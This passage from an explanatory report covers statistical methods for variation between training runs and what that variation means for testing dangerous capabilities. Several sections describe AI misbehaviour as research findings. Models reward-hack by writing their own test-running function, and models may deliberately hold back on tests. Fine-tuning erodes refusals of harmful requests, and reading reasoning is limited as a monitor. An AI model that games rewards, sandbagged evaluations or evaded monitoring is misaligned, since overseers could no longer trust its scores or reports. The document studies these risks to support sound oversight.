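combined score = best × (1 − (best − mean)).

For Falcon on the rhyming task, this gives 0.74 × (1 − 0.57), or about 0.32. This measure lowers the scores of unreliable models, but like any single summary, it doesn't show whether a few prompts work well or all of them work moderately well. Sclar and colleagues recommend reporting the range instead.

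The best prompt's score is also partly luck, and the share due to luck grows as a researcher tries more prompts. With 17 equally good prompts and a standard error of 3 points, the winner would look about 5 points better than it is. Retesting the winner on new questions gives a fairer estimate.

A researcher comparing several training runs should first summarize each run's scores across prompts separately. In the example with lettered answers, all five runs score close to 70% with their best prompts, which shows that every run has the knowledge. With their worst prompts, two runs still score 70% but the other three score near zero, which shows that those three depend on the right prompt.

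Faghih and colleagues apply the same idea to single questions. They measure the share of questions a model answers correctly with at least one wording, and the share it answers correctly with every wording. Guessing can inflate the first figure on multiple-choice tests. A model that guesses independently among four options for each of five wordings will get at least one right 76% of the time. Faghih and colleagues mostly avoid this problem by using questions without listed options.

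### Rates over a stated set of prompts

How often a model misbehaves depends on which prompts a researcher includes. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained GPT-4o on insecure code, its alignment score was 32 points below the control's on the question "What is your wish?" but only 2 points below on a complaint about a husband. The gap averaged 11.7 points on the eight questions that Betley and colleagues had highlighted and 6.5 points on a broader set of 48.

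Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, make the set of prompts explicit. They use a fixed formula to turn random numbers into short sequences of text, so that every possible prompt has a defined probability. They then estimate how often a behaviour, such as an extremely long answer, exceeds a chosen level. Sampling prompts directly would rarely produce a severe case, so they work in stages:

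1. Draw a set of random prompts and measure how severe each response is.
2. Keep the most severe fraction, such as a tenth, and set a threshold at the mildest of these.
3. Generate new prompts by varying the ones kept, and accept only those whose responses pass the threshold.
4. Repeat until a good share of responses reach the level of concern, then multiply the fractions together.

If two stages each keep a tenth, and 30% of the final set reaches the level of concern, the estimated rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.3%. Eshra and colleagues applied the method to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ten open models. Some estimates needed as few as 200 responses.

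The estimates changed substantially with a different formula for generating prompts. Each rate is therefore treated as a property of the model and the set of prompts together, and isn't presented as the rate in everyday use. Researchers comparing training runs need to use the same set of prompts for every run.

Even then, two runs with the same rate of misbehaviour can differ in how it is spread across prompts. One run might misbehave in 1% of its answers to every prompt, while another might misbehave every time on one prompt in a hundred and never on the rest. Anyone who finds one of those prompts can make the second run misbehave every time.

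## Statistical models that separate the sources of variation

A test result depends on the training run, the questions, the wording of the prompt and chance in the model's answers. A hierarchical model uses one set of results to estimate how much each contributes. Researchers can then tell whether they need more runs, more questions or more repeats.

### Splitting a score into parts

A simple version covers runs, test items and repeated attempts:

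score = overall mean + run effect + item effect + interaction + noise.

The run effect is how far a run's average lies above or below the average of all runs. The item effect is how much easier or harder an item is than usual. The interaction is how much better or worse a run does on a particular item than expected from the run and item effects. Noise is the variation between repeated attempts by the same run at the same item.

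Suppose two runs attempt two questions so many times that the noise averages out.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Run average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| Run B | 50% | 30% | 40% |
| Question average | 65% | 35% | 50% |

Run A's effect is +10 points and question 1's effect is +15, which together would give run A 75% on question 1. Run A scores 80%, so the interaction is +5 points.

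With many runs, the spread of the run effects matters more than any single effect. Statisticians call them random effects because they treat each one as a draw from a population with its own variance, in this case the effects of all runs of the recipe.

Runs and questions are crossed in this example, because every run answers every question. If each run had its own questions, a high score could mean either a good run or easy questions. Runs are nested within architectures, because each run has only one architecture. Repeats are nested too, because each belongs to one run and one question.

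### Thirty seeds for each of two architectures

*Memory or a Clock?*, the study of grid-world agents mentioned earlier, applies this model to 60 training runs. Each agent had 32 steps to find and pick up a red ball, and could see only a small area in front of it. Thirty agents had an LSTM, a component that carries information from one step to the next, and the other thirty had no memory. Both architectures used the same 30 seeds. After training, each agent played the same 64 test maps four times, with the same weights but different random draws for choosing its actions.

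The agents with memory succeeded on 84.0% of the maps on average, and those without memory on 58.9%. The agent with memory did better for 29 of the 30 seeds and tied for the other.

The repeated plays make it possible to separate the sources of variation. If the same agent gets different results on the same map, the difference is noise. The interaction is the variation between agent-map pairs that remains after subtracting the noise and the average effects of agents and maps. The seed variance is the variation between the agents' averages beyond what interaction and noise would produce.

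The table shows the result for the agents without memory, counting a success as 1 and a failure as 0. The last two columns come from dividing the interaction and noise by 64.

| Source | Variance of one attempt | Share | Variance of an agent's score on 64 maps | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training seed | 0.0032 | 1% | 0.0032 | 58% |
| Map | 0.0911 | 37% | none (same maps for all) | 0% |
| Interaction of seed and map | 0.0184 | 8% | 0.0003 | 5% |
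| Noise | 0.1313 | 54% | 0.0021 | 37% |

The seed has little effect on any one attempt, but it accounts for most of the difference between the agents' scores because averaging over 64 maps reduces the noise but not the seed effect. For the agents with memory, noise makes up only 16% of the variance between scores.

### Why thousands of answers from one model remain one run

For an average over several runs that all face the same items,

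variance of the average = run variance / runs + interaction variance / (runs × items) + noise variance / (runs × items × repeats).

More items or repeats reduce only the last two terms, so reducing the first requires more runs. If one of the agents without memory plays each of the 64 maps 100 times, the estimate of the recipe's average from its 6,400 attempts has a standard error of 5.9 points. If ten of these agents each play every map once, the standard error from their 640 attempts is 2.4 points. A researcher who treated the 6,400 attempts as independent would report a standard error of 0.6 points, almost ten times too small. Those attempts measure the one agent precisely but do little to reduce uncertainty about the population of runs.

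*Memory or a Clock?* calculates how many seeds a comparison of the two architectures needs for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. A 20-point difference takes 3 seeds, a 10-point difference takes 11 and a 5-point difference takes 43. Playing every map three times instead of once reduces the 43 seeds only to 36.

Pass-or-fail results require far more seeds. In this study, an agent counts as having learned the task if it succeeds on about 75% or more of 32 maps at two checkpoints in a row. Agents close to that cut-off pass or fail largely by luck, and the study attributes 76% of the variation in pass-or-fail results to noise. Detecting a 10-point difference in the share of agents that pass would take 93 seeds, or 46 if each agent played each map three times. A count of successful runs is therefore reliable only when few runs score near the cut-off.

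Claims about new maps are even harder to support, because the map variance no longer cancels out. With 64 maps, that variance alone gives the agents without memory a margin of error of about ±7 points, regardless of the number of seeds. Reducing the margin to ±5 points would take at least 140 maps.

A reliable difference between architectures can still be attributed to the wrong cause. In a further experiment, a network without memory but of the same size as the LSTM came within 3.3 points of it on new maps when it received the current step number as an input. Most of the apparent benefit of memory came from keeping track of the step number, which was useful because the reward shrank with every step.

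### Partial pooling

Suppose one of the agents without memory scores 75%, when the average for its architecture is 59%. A researcher could take the 75% at face value, or could assume that all the agents are equally good and estimate 59%. Partial pooling gives an estimate in between:

estimate = overall mean + *w* × (run's score − overall mean),

*w* = real variance between runs / (real variance between runs + noise variance of a score).

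After one play of each map, *w* is 0.63 and the estimate is 69%. After three plays, *w* rises to 0.84, and a score of 75% would give an estimate of 72%. The less data there is on a run, the more its estimate moves towards the average of the others. A hierarchical model makes this adjustment at every level at once.

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) applies partial pooling to tests of language models. The framework, from the UK AI Security Institute, covers variation between repeated answers to a question, between questions in a subdomain, between subdomains in a domain, and between language models. It models the logit of each success probability, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which keeps every estimated probability between 0% and 100%. The framework is Bayesian, so the researcher states in advance how plausible different values are (the prior), then updates this with the data to get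 a range for each quantity.

In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an estimated success rate of 47% on 1,257 coding questions and 84% on 6,768 reasoning questions. An average over all the answers would be about 78%, because most of the questions test reasoning. The hierarchical estimate of overall performance is midway between the two domains' success rates.

Luettgau and colleagues analysed 165 agent tasks with about ten attempts each, and most tasks had a success rate of either 0% or 100%. A beta-binomial model, which draws success rates from a distribution that can peak near both 0% and 100%, fitted these results better than an ordinary binomial model. The two peaks come from easy and hard tasks, and the data don't show whether training runs form distinct groups.

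None of the statistical models in the paper has a level for training runs. Each language model in its examples comes from a single run, so the estimated "model" effect combines the recipe with chance variation in that run. A run level would add only one line to the equations, but its variance can't be estimated unless at least some recipes have several runs. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) uses the same framework to check whether a test stopped early supports the same conclusions as all 2,000 trials. It calls the 2,000 trials a "full run", but this doesn't refer to a training run.

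### Real differences and test-set noise

A classifier that always gives the same answer to the same image has no repeat noise, but its score still depends partly on which images are in the test. Jordan, whose 60,000 classifiers showed that lucky runs do not stay lucky on new images, also derived a way to estimate the real spread between runs:

real variance ≈ variance of the scores − (1/*n*²) × sum over images of ε(1 − ε).

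Here *n* is the number of test images and ε is the share of runs that get a given image wrong. The subtracted term is the variance the scores would have if a run's mistakes on different images were independent. (The exact formula multiplies the result by *n*/(*n* − 1), which makes almost no difference with 10,000 images.)

The mistakes were close to independent after full training. For example, 36.2% of runs got one image right and 60.7% got another right. If the mistakes were independent, 22.0% of runs would have got both right, and 21.8% did.

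| Passes through the training data | Standard deviation of scores | If mistakes were independent | Estimated real standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.56 points | 0.22 | 0.52 |
| 64 | 0.149 points | 0.145 | 0.033 |

Most of the spread after four passes reflects real differences between runs, but after 64 passes nearly all of it comes from the choice of test images. Jordan also fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases. The real standard deviation was 0.21 points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger one, although the raw figures were much closer, at 0.80 and 2.24. For classifiers trained on photographs, the real standard deviation was 0.034 points on ordinary test photographs and 0.257 on sketches.

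Jordan treats the interaction between runs and test items as noise, while *Memory or a Clock?* counts it as a real difference between agents on its fixed set of maps. Both choices are correct. Jordan asks how well a run would do on new images from the same source, where the run's strengths and weaknesses on particular images average out.

Two groups of runs would clearly affect Jordan's measure. If 30% of runs score 80% on 1,000 questions and the rest score 5%, the standard deviation across runs is about 34 points, whereas independent mistakes alone would produce about 1.4. But a single group with widely spread scores could have the same real variance, so the measure can't establish that there are two groups.

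### Ideas, programs and seeds

What counts as a repeat depends on what counts as the recipe. Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *The Implementation Lottery*, studied AI agents that do machine-learning research. Such agents often judge an idea by the score of one program. Ning and colleagues instead wrote down an idea, such as stopping training early or removing uninformative features, and had an AI agent implement it many times independently. They made 3,048 attempts on 31 datasets and ran the working programs with three seeds each. The levels are nested:

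score = dataset mean + idea effect + program effect + seed effect.

In the largest set of experiments, different programs for the same idea had a standard deviation of about 1.2 points with one way of running the AI agent and 1.0 with another. Different seeds for the same program had a standard deviation of less than 0.5 points in both cases, and about 78% of the programs had exactly the same accuracy with all three seeds. Rerunning one program with new seeds would have shown little of the variation that comes from writing the program again. Seeds alone would likewise understate the variation between laboratories that write their own code from the same published description of a training method.

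Ning and colleagues also use a standard formula for the number of seeds per program that gives the most precise estimate for a fixed budget:

best number of seeds = (seed standard deviation / program standard deviation) × √(cost of a program / cost of a seed).

With the first way of running the agent, writing and checking a program took 2.6 times as long as testing it with one seed. The formula gives 0.6 seeds per program, so one is enough. A second seed would be worthwhile only if writing and checking a program took at least 13 times as long as testing it with one seed. The same reasoning applies to training runs. Training a large model takes far more compute than asking it a question, so it makes sense to ask each model many questions, even though the answers cannot replace further runs.

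The researchers then tested the assumption that program and seed effects follow bell curves. They fitted the curves to half of the programs and predicted how often averages of five programs from the other half would favour a different idea. They predicted 13% and 8% for the two ways of running the agent, but the actual rates were 17% and 12%. A different rule for breaking ties removes the first discrepancy but not the second.

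One dataset shows how a bell curve can fit results poorly. The accuracy of eight programs for the same idea had a standard deviation of 13.7 points. Two were 55.9% accurate, while another was only 17.1% accurate because it capped training at 300 steps and stopped before reaching a solution. An AI judge found that all eight followed the written description.

### Spread that changes with training size

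Many hierarchical models also assume that the spread between runs is the same for every recipe. In *A Tale of Two Variances*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested how this spread changes with the amount of training data. They trained small networks to make numerical predictions with a stated uncertainty, using nine training set sizes from 10 to 2,000 examples. At each size they did 50 runs, each with a new sample of data and new initial weights, and measured the prediction error.

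With some training methods, the variance between runs fell smoothly as the amount of data increased, but with a method in which the network learns to estimate its own uncertainty, the variance peaked at intermediate amounts of data on several datasets. On data from a simulated robot arm, it peaked at 500 examples, where the standard deviation was 40% of the mean error and only 7 of the 50 runs (14%) were within 10% of the mean. On bicycle-rental data, it peaked at 100 examples, where the standard deviation was 94% of the mean error and about three runs in 50 were within 10% of the mean.

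Zhan and colleagues report correlations above 0.96 between the variance at a given size and the error of relying on one run. Such correlations are nearly guaranteed, because they define that error as the standard deviation divided by the mean. Their test of a modified loss function is more informative. With it, the variance on the robot-arm data declined steadily, so the peak in variance depended on the training method as well as on the amount of data.

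A mixture could produce this rise and fall. If more data gradually raises the success probability *p* from 0 to 1, the variance between the groups is largest when *p* is one half. Zhan and colleagues did not test this explanation, and a few runs with very large errors could also produce a peak. Plots of the individual runs at the peak would help distinguish the two explanations. In either case, a model that assumes the spread is constant or shrinks steadily with size would predict too narrow a range for a single run at the sizes where runs differ most.

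### Where a single bell curve fails

Suppose 30% of runs score 80% and the other 70% score 5%. The mean is 27.5% and the standard deviation is about 34 points. The table compares these runs with the predictions of two bell curves, one with the same mean and standard deviation and one fitted to the logits of the scores.

| Score | Actual share of runs | Bell curve on scores | Bell curve on logits |
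|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0% | 0% | 21% | 0% |
| 20% to 60% | 0% | 41% | 30% |
| Above 70% | 30% | 11% | 10% |

Switching to logits removes the impossible scores but still puts almost a third of the runs in the empty gap. If the test measures a dangerous skill, the last row matters most, because both curves understate the share of highly capable runs by about two-thirds. A beta curve of the kind Luettgau and colleagues use puts fewer runs in the gap, about 18%, but it peaks at 0% and 100% instead of 5% and 80%.

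Assuming a bell curve does less harm when a researcher needs only the variance from each source or the standard error of a mean, since neither calculation depends on the shape of the distribution. The assumption is more harmful when estimating the ability of individual runs. Partial pooling, for example, moves every run's estimate towards the average of 27.5%, a score that no run gets. A run that answers 8 of 10 questions correctly has an estimated ability of 74%, although runs in the successful group average 80%.

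### A model with hidden groups

The alternative is the two-group model described earlier, extended so that the success probability depends on architecture and model size. For run *i* and question *j*:

*z*ᵢ = 1 with probability *p*ᵢ, and 0 otherwise

logit(*p*ᵢ) = *A* + *B* × log₂(model size)

ability of run *i* = *M* + *u*ᵢ

logit(chance that run *i* answers question *j* correctly) = ability of run *i* + *b*ⱼ + *c*ᵢⱼ

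The hidden label *z*ᵢ is 1 if the run has learned the skill. *A* differs between architectures, and *B* is the change in the log-odds of success each time the model doubles in size. *M* is the average ability of the run's group, and *u*ᵢ is the run's own deviation from it, drawn from a bell curve whose width can differ between groups. The last line adds the question's easiness, *b*ⱼ, and the interaction, *c*ᵢⱼ, which can be separated from noise only if runs answer the same question more than once. If a study uses several prompts, the statistical model also needs a prompt effect, which should be allowed to differ between the groups because some prompts work for only some runs.

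Because *z*ᵢ is hidden, the fitting program considers both possibilities:

probability of a run's answers = *p* × probability if it succeeded + (1 − *p*) × probability if it failed.

In the population where 30% of runs average 80% and the rest average 5%, a run in either group is unlikely to answer exactly 4 of 10 questions correctly, but that score is about six times as likely in the successful group. Given that group's smaller size, a run with this score has a 71% chance of belonging to it. The model with a single bell curve would estimate the run's ability at about 38%. Testing the run on more questions would show which group it belongs to.

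Partial pooling also improves estimates of the success probability. In the next example, researchers train ten runs at each of four sizes, and every run clearly succeeds or fails. The last column comes from fitting the second equation to all 40 runs of one architecture.

| Relative model size | Successes | Estimate from this size alone (95% interval) | Estimate from all four sizes (95% interval) |
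|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 of 10 | 10% (0% to 45%) | 11% (3% to 35%) |
| 2 | 3 of 10 | 30% (7% to 65%) | 29% (15% to 50%) |
| 4 | 6 of 10 | 60% (26% to 88%) | 58% (38% to 75%) |
| 8 | 8 of 10 | 80% (44% to 97%) | 82% (55% to 94%) |

The narrower intervals depend on assuming that the log-odds rise in a straight line. In the counting experiment described earlier, the share of successful runs fell and then rose with width, so a straight line would have been wrong. The equation also can't give a probability of exactly zero, which is the correct value for a recipe below the minimum capacity. With enough runs, researchers can estimate a separate probability for each size and pool these estimates only loosely.

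### Choosing priors

With ten runs at each size, the priors can affect the answer. Reasonable starting points on the logit scale are:

- For the failing group's average, a bell curve centred on the score of a model without the skill. On a multiple-choice test this may be the guessing rate.
- For the difference between the groups, a distribution that allows only positive values and favours large ones, such as 2 to 6. The gap between 5% and 80% is 4.3.
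- For the spread within each group, the positive half of a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 0.5.
- For the log-odds of success at a middling size, a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1.5, which gives fairly even weight to most success probabilities.
- For the effect of doubling the size, a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1.

A very wide prior favors extreme success probabilities. If the log-odds of success had a standard deviation of 10 instead of 1.5, the prior would put 77% of its weight on success probabilities below 5% or above 95%. A narrow prior can be just as harmful. In one example, Luettgau and colleagues give the spread between domains a prior with a standard deviation of 0.1, which thousands of answers easily outweigh. The same prior on the spread between five training runs would all but rule out large differences in advance,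 because 0.1 in log-odds is only about 2.5 percentage points near 50%.

Luettgau and colleagues recommend a prior predictive check, which simulates scores from the priors alone. If most simulated recipes always or never succeed, or if the two groups nearly always overlap, the priors need changing.

### Label switching

The model fits the data equally well whichever group is numbered 1, a problem called label switching. Bayesian software explores possible values in a long series of random steps, called a chain, and usually runs several chains. Suppose 30% of the runs average 80% and the other 70% average 5%. If the chains spend half their time on each numbering, both groups will appear to contain 50% of the runs and average 42.5%, which matches neither actual group.

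Requiring the successful group to have the higher average ability prevents this, and the positive difference in the list of priors already imposes that requirement. Clusters based on strategy may have no natural order, because two strategies can reach the same score. In that case, researchers can match up the labels after fitting, or report only quantities that do not depend on labels, such as the probability that two particular runs belong to the same group.

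Label switching often shows up as disagreement between chains. R-hat, a standard measure of this disagreement, compares the variation between chains with the variation within them and should be very close to 1. But R-hat can also be close to 1 when every chain switches equally often, so plotting the chains is also useful.

### Checks against simulated data

A complicated model can run without errors and still give wrong answers, so researchers should test it on data for which they know the truth. *Memory or a Clock?* checked its variance calculations this way. For a model with hidden groups, the procedure could be:

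1. Choose a success probability and group averages, and simulate as many runs and answers as the real study will have.
2. Fit the model and record whether its 90% interval contains the true success probability.
3. Repeat this several hundred times with values drawn from the priors. About 90% of the intervals should contain the truth.
4. Simulate runs from a single wide or skewed group, and count how often the analysis favours two groups anyway.

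A researcher can check a fitted model by simulating new runs from it and comparing them with the actual ones. If ten runs have the mean and standard deviation in the example above, a single bell curve predicts about four scores between 20% and 60%. Under that model, the chance of seeing none is roughly 0.5%, so even ten runs can cast serious doubt on it. The researcher has to choose the range before looking at the scores, since almost any set of ten has an empty stretch somewhere.

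Researchers can compare the one-group and two-group models by fitting both to some of the runs and checking which better predicts the runs left out. This directly tests how well each model describes the population of runs. They should leave out whole runs rather than a few answers from each, because a run's remaining answers already show how good it is, and both models will then predict the missing ones about equally well.

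## What run-level variation means for monitoring dangerous capabilities

A capability threshold is the level of dangerous ability at which a developer or regulator believes extra safeguards are needed. Developers test models to judge whether the models have reached it. If training runs that use the same recipe differ, a result from one model may not hold for the next. An average over several runs can also fall below the threshold while some of the runs are far above it.

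### How developers compare scores with thresholds

Anthropic and OpenAI define their thresholds in words, not as test scores. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, has one for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons. Another covers automated research. Anthropic would consider it met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubled in speed and automation was a plausible cause.

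No single test measures either ability, so staff have to weigh results from many tests along with other evidence. In October 2024, Anthropic gave up prespecified tests and instead required a reasoned case that a model was far enough from each threshold. It now publishes risk reports every three to six months, with test results for each model covered. Anthropic's policy does not mention repeated training runs or random seeds.

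OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the other main example, and in May OpenAI (2026) still described it as the foundation of its approach to severe risks. It has two capability levels. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, High capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and Critical capability could open new ones. An outside review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, notes that the framework does not discuss the details of the capability tests.

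OpenAI followed this process with a model called Astra. Under the definition in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model can reach the Critical level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. On August 7, OpenAI announced that, based on test results and expert assessments, it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. On September 1, after more tests, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached the Critical level. The August announcement does not mention other training runs.

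"Cannot rule out" is a cautious standard because doubt about whether a model has a dangerous capability counts in favour of safeguards. A developer could treat doubt about whether the next training run will produce that capability the same way.

### Ten pilot runs and a threshold of 50%

Suppose a developer devises a test of a dangerous skill and decides that a score above 50% crosses the threshold. It then trains ten pilot runs with the same recipe. Eight score 5% and two score 80%, so the mean is

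(8 × 5 + 2 × 80) / 10 = 20%.

Two of the ten runs are 30 points above the threshold, but the usual 95% confidence interval for this mean is about −3% to 43%, which is entirely below it. A developer who looked only at the mean could conclude that the recipe is safe.

If the true share of such runs is 20%, the chance that three further runs include at least one above the threshold is

1 − 0.8³ = 0.488,

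or about 49%. Ten pilot runs give only a rough estimate of the share, though. The 95% interval for two in ten runs from 3% to 56%, and across that range the chance for three further runs goes from 7% to 91%.

### Why the released model's own score may be enough

The main objection to this is that a developer tests the model it will release. If that model scores 5%, it makes no difference to users that another seed would have produced a model that scores 80%, because nobody will use that other model.

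The objection is right about many decisions. Before any test, there is a 20% chance that the developer in the example has trained a model above the threshold. If the model then scores 5% on a few hundred questions, that chance falls close to zero, provided the test brings out what the model can do. If the release model instead scores 80%, the recipe's average of 20% does not justify leaving out the safeguards.

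OpenAI did not need to train a second Astra to make its decision about the first. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes testing the company's models and safeguards at each stage from training to release, with a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. If a model stays on the company's own servers and nobody trains it further, the company learns more from good tests of that model than from any number of tests of models from other runs of the same training recipe.

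So the objection holds when four conditions are met:

- The developer releases exactly the weights that it tested.
- Nobody trains those weights further.
- The test reliably brings out the skill.
- The decision concerns only this model.

Each condition can fail, and the rest of the argument is about how often that happens and how much it matters.

### Forecasts from smaller models

Developers make some decisions before they have a model to test. For example, a developer may want to know whether a planned run is likely to cross a threshold, so that it can tighten security before training starts.

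Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, called for a sixfold buffer in scale between the models it had tested and a threshold. In an October 2024 note on its policy updates page, Anthropic (2026) explained that it could not predict this buffer confidently with its methods and that it had relied on rough predictions instead. It judged the risk minimal because capabilities were then improving more smoothly with scale, but added that quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

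A smooth rise in average scores does not rule out a sudden jump in the next model. In the addition experiment, the mean score rose fairly smoothly with model size even though individual runs split into two groups.

OpenAI has also used smaller runs as evidence. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that OpenAI had put its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold after a security incident in July 2026 and the early results on Astra. In the meantime, OpenAI carried out smaller-scale training and evaluations to see how models behaved and whether its safeguards worked. How useful that evidence is depends partly on the number of small runs, because a problem that develops in only a fifth of runs will usually not appear in a single one.

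The best data on such forecasts concern reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded 325 reinforcement-learning runs on programming problems. In most runs, a model could earn full reward by writing its own version of the function that ran the tests. The paper defines the onset of hacking as the first training step where the model cheated in at least half of its attempts.

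The main comparison used eight recipes for a model with 4 billion weights, each trained with ten seeds. The recipes differed in the order of the prompts, the learning rate and the number of attempts at each prompt. The onset varied between recipes and between runs of the same recipe. To measure how well a few runs represent a recipe, the researchers repeatedly split its ten runs into two sets of five. The median onsets of the two sets differed by 24% on average. When training ended with the prompts that the untrained model hacked most often, the difference was 45%.

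Deng and colleagues then built a simulator that tracks the probability of a correct answer, a hack or some other result for each prompt, and learns how each batch of attempts shifts those probabilities. They fitted it to ten runs of a smaller model with 0.6 billion weights and used it to predict the larger model's onset. The predicted median was off by 11%, less than half the error from using five real runs.

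They also used the simulator to choose four new prompt orders. In real training, hacking began on average 97% later with these orders than with four standard ones. One of the standard orders, easiest prompts first, led to hacking earlier than many of the others, possibly because honest solutions became rarer once only hard problems remained.

For safety, the runs that start to hack unusually early matter more than the median run, but the simulator loses almost all its advantage over five real runs when predicting them. Both were scored on predicting the step by which the earliest fifth of runs had begun to hack, with late predictions penalised more heavily than early ones. The simulator's average error was 7.9%, compared with 8.3% for the five real runs, and it did worse than they did on three of the eight recipes.

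The method also needs examples to learn from. Deng and colleagues knew what the loophole was and could detect its use, and the small model used it too. If no small run had shown a particular dangerous skill, the simulator would have nothing to fit.

### How late a test can notice a crossing

Even tests that never raise false alarms tend to detect late that a threshold has been crossed. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models this delay mathematically. It places all dangers on one scale of severity and uses the most severe danger that any test detects as its estimate. This estimate is a lower bound because tests in the model can miss a danger but cannot detect one that isn't there.

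If a model's real level is *y*, the probability that the estimate is *x* or lower is

P(estimate ≤ *x*) = exp(−∫ *r*(*u*) d*u*), with the integral running from *x* to *y*.

Here *r*(*u*) is the sensitivity of the tests at level *u*. In the simplest case, the sensitivity is a constant *k*. The probability is then exp(−*k*(*y* − *x*)), and the estimate falls short of the real level by about 1/*k* on average.

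Suppose *k* is 0.5 and the threshold is at level 8. The chance of detecting a model that has just reached the threshold is almost zero. It rises to 1 − exp(−1), or 63%, at level 10 and to 95% at level 14. The model may therefore progress from level 8 to level 14 before the developer knows it has crossed the threshold.

Bova and colleagues trace poor detection to uncertainty about how capabilities will develop and to competition between developers. They recommend dividing resources between tests close to the current estimated level and tests for more severe dangers. Their results come from simulations, and they acknowledge that the sensitivity of real tests is hard to measure.

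Their model gives each AI system one level of danger at a given time and has no term for variation between runs. Including this variation lengthens the delay. If only a fifth of runs reach level 10 and the rest stay far below the threshold, testing one run has a 13% chance of detecting the danger (0.2 × 0.63). Better tests can raise this to at most 20%, and raising it further requires testing more runs.

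### Retraining with the same recipe

Developers retrain models to fix faults, add recent data or produce a new version. Each retraining is a new draw from the population of runs, so a safe result for the old model does not show that the new one is safe. In the example with ten pilots, a developer that retrains three times has a 49% chance of producing at least one model above the threshold.

This is a problem only if the developer relies on the old result. Between its regular reports, Anthropic publishes a new risk analysis when it releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. If it based that judgement mainly on broad tests, it could overlook a retrained model that was about as good overall but had gained one dangerous skill. Testing each new model for each dangerous skill would prevent this.

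Relying on old results about training methods is harder to avoid. Developers choose a method because it made an earlier model safer, and they can't recheck every such claim each time. *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) shows how misleading a single run can be. Mendi and Bent trained a model with 8 billion weights to decide when to speak up in a group conversation, and asked whether its written reasoning influenced its decisions. This matters for safety because OpenAI and others monitor models partly by reading their reasoning.

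The researchers cut off the model's reasoning halfway, or replaced it with meaningless filler of the same length, and counted how often the decision changed. If the content of the reasoning matters, filler should change more decisions than a cut does. Before reinforcement learning, filler changed 40.3% of decisions and cutting changed 27.7%, a difference of 12.6 points. They then trained the model on two kinds of reward, with three seeds for each.

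| Reward | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions only | 4.6 | −7.0 | 11.0 | 2.9 |
| Correct decisions, with a bonus for relying on reasoning | 8.0 | 11.0 | 6.3 | 8.4 |

With the first reward, the effect changed sign from one seed to another, and each of the three results was statistically significant on its own. Comparing only the second seeds would suggest that the bonus adds 18 points, while comparing only the third would suggest that it subtracts almost 5. When each run counts as one observation, the two means differ by 5.6 points with a standard error of about 5.4, so the study gives no good reason to prefer either reward. Mendi and Bent draw the same conclusion and recommend comparing rewards across independent runs.

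The emergent-misalignment study of 12 models found a similar problem with a safety measure. The last step at which training could safely stop differed between two seeds of the same model.

### Fine-tuning by other people

A developer that publishes a model's weights or sells a fine-tuning service no longer controls the last stage of training. Everyone who fine-tunes the model produces a new run that the developer never tested.

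Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, measured how much such runs differ. They fine-tuned two small open models on two ordinary question-and-answer datasets, after removing any examples about safety. They used five seeds for each combination of model and dataset, and saved the model after each of five passes through the data. They gave every saved model 440 harmful requests and recorded the share it fulfilled.

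Fine-tuning made both models substantially more willing to help with harmful requests for every dataset and seed tested, but the size of the increase depended on the seed. In the most extreme case, copies of a Llama model with 1 billion weights fulfilled between 73% and 82% of the requests after four passes through the training data. A developer with a limit of 80% would approve one of these copies and reject another.

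Part of that nine-point gap is due to chance. With 440 requests, random variation in the wording of the answers gives each score a standard error of at most 2 points, so the scores of five models equally likely to comply could easily span about 4 points. The gap is also the largest of several dozen that Fraser and colleagues could have highlighted. The variation between seeds is therefore probably smaller than the headline figures suggest, and the evidence for a general loss of safety is stronger.

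The study measures willingness to help, which is different from ability. A model that agrees to explain how to make a weapon may explain it badly. But willingness matters to a developer whose safeguards depend on refusals, and even rare outcomes become likely across many customers. If 1% of fine-tuned copies lost an important safeguard, and a hundred customers each fine-tuned one copy independently, there would be a 63% chance that at least one copy lost it.

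### Fine-tuning as a way to measure ability

Developers also fine-tune models to find out what they can do, which evaluators call elicitation. A model may score badly on a test because it refuses to answer, misunderstands the format or deliberately holds back. Further training on the task can remove these obstacles, and the score afterwards is a better guide to what a determined user could get from the model.

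This use of fine-tuning is the most serious difficulty for the released-model objection, because even when the developer tests the exact weights it will release, the measurement involves a new training run with its own random choices. If a fifth of elicitation runs bring out the skill, a developer that tries once has an 80% chance of missing it.

Such failures do happen. The first attempt to train the computer-use agent described earlier failed, but several repeats succeeded. Similarly, only some of the partly reset Qwen models recovered the ability to answer in the required format.

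Fine-tuning may teach a model a skill it didn't already have. A developer can check this by fine-tuning a weaker model on the same data. If the weaker model then does just as well, the data probably supplied the skill.

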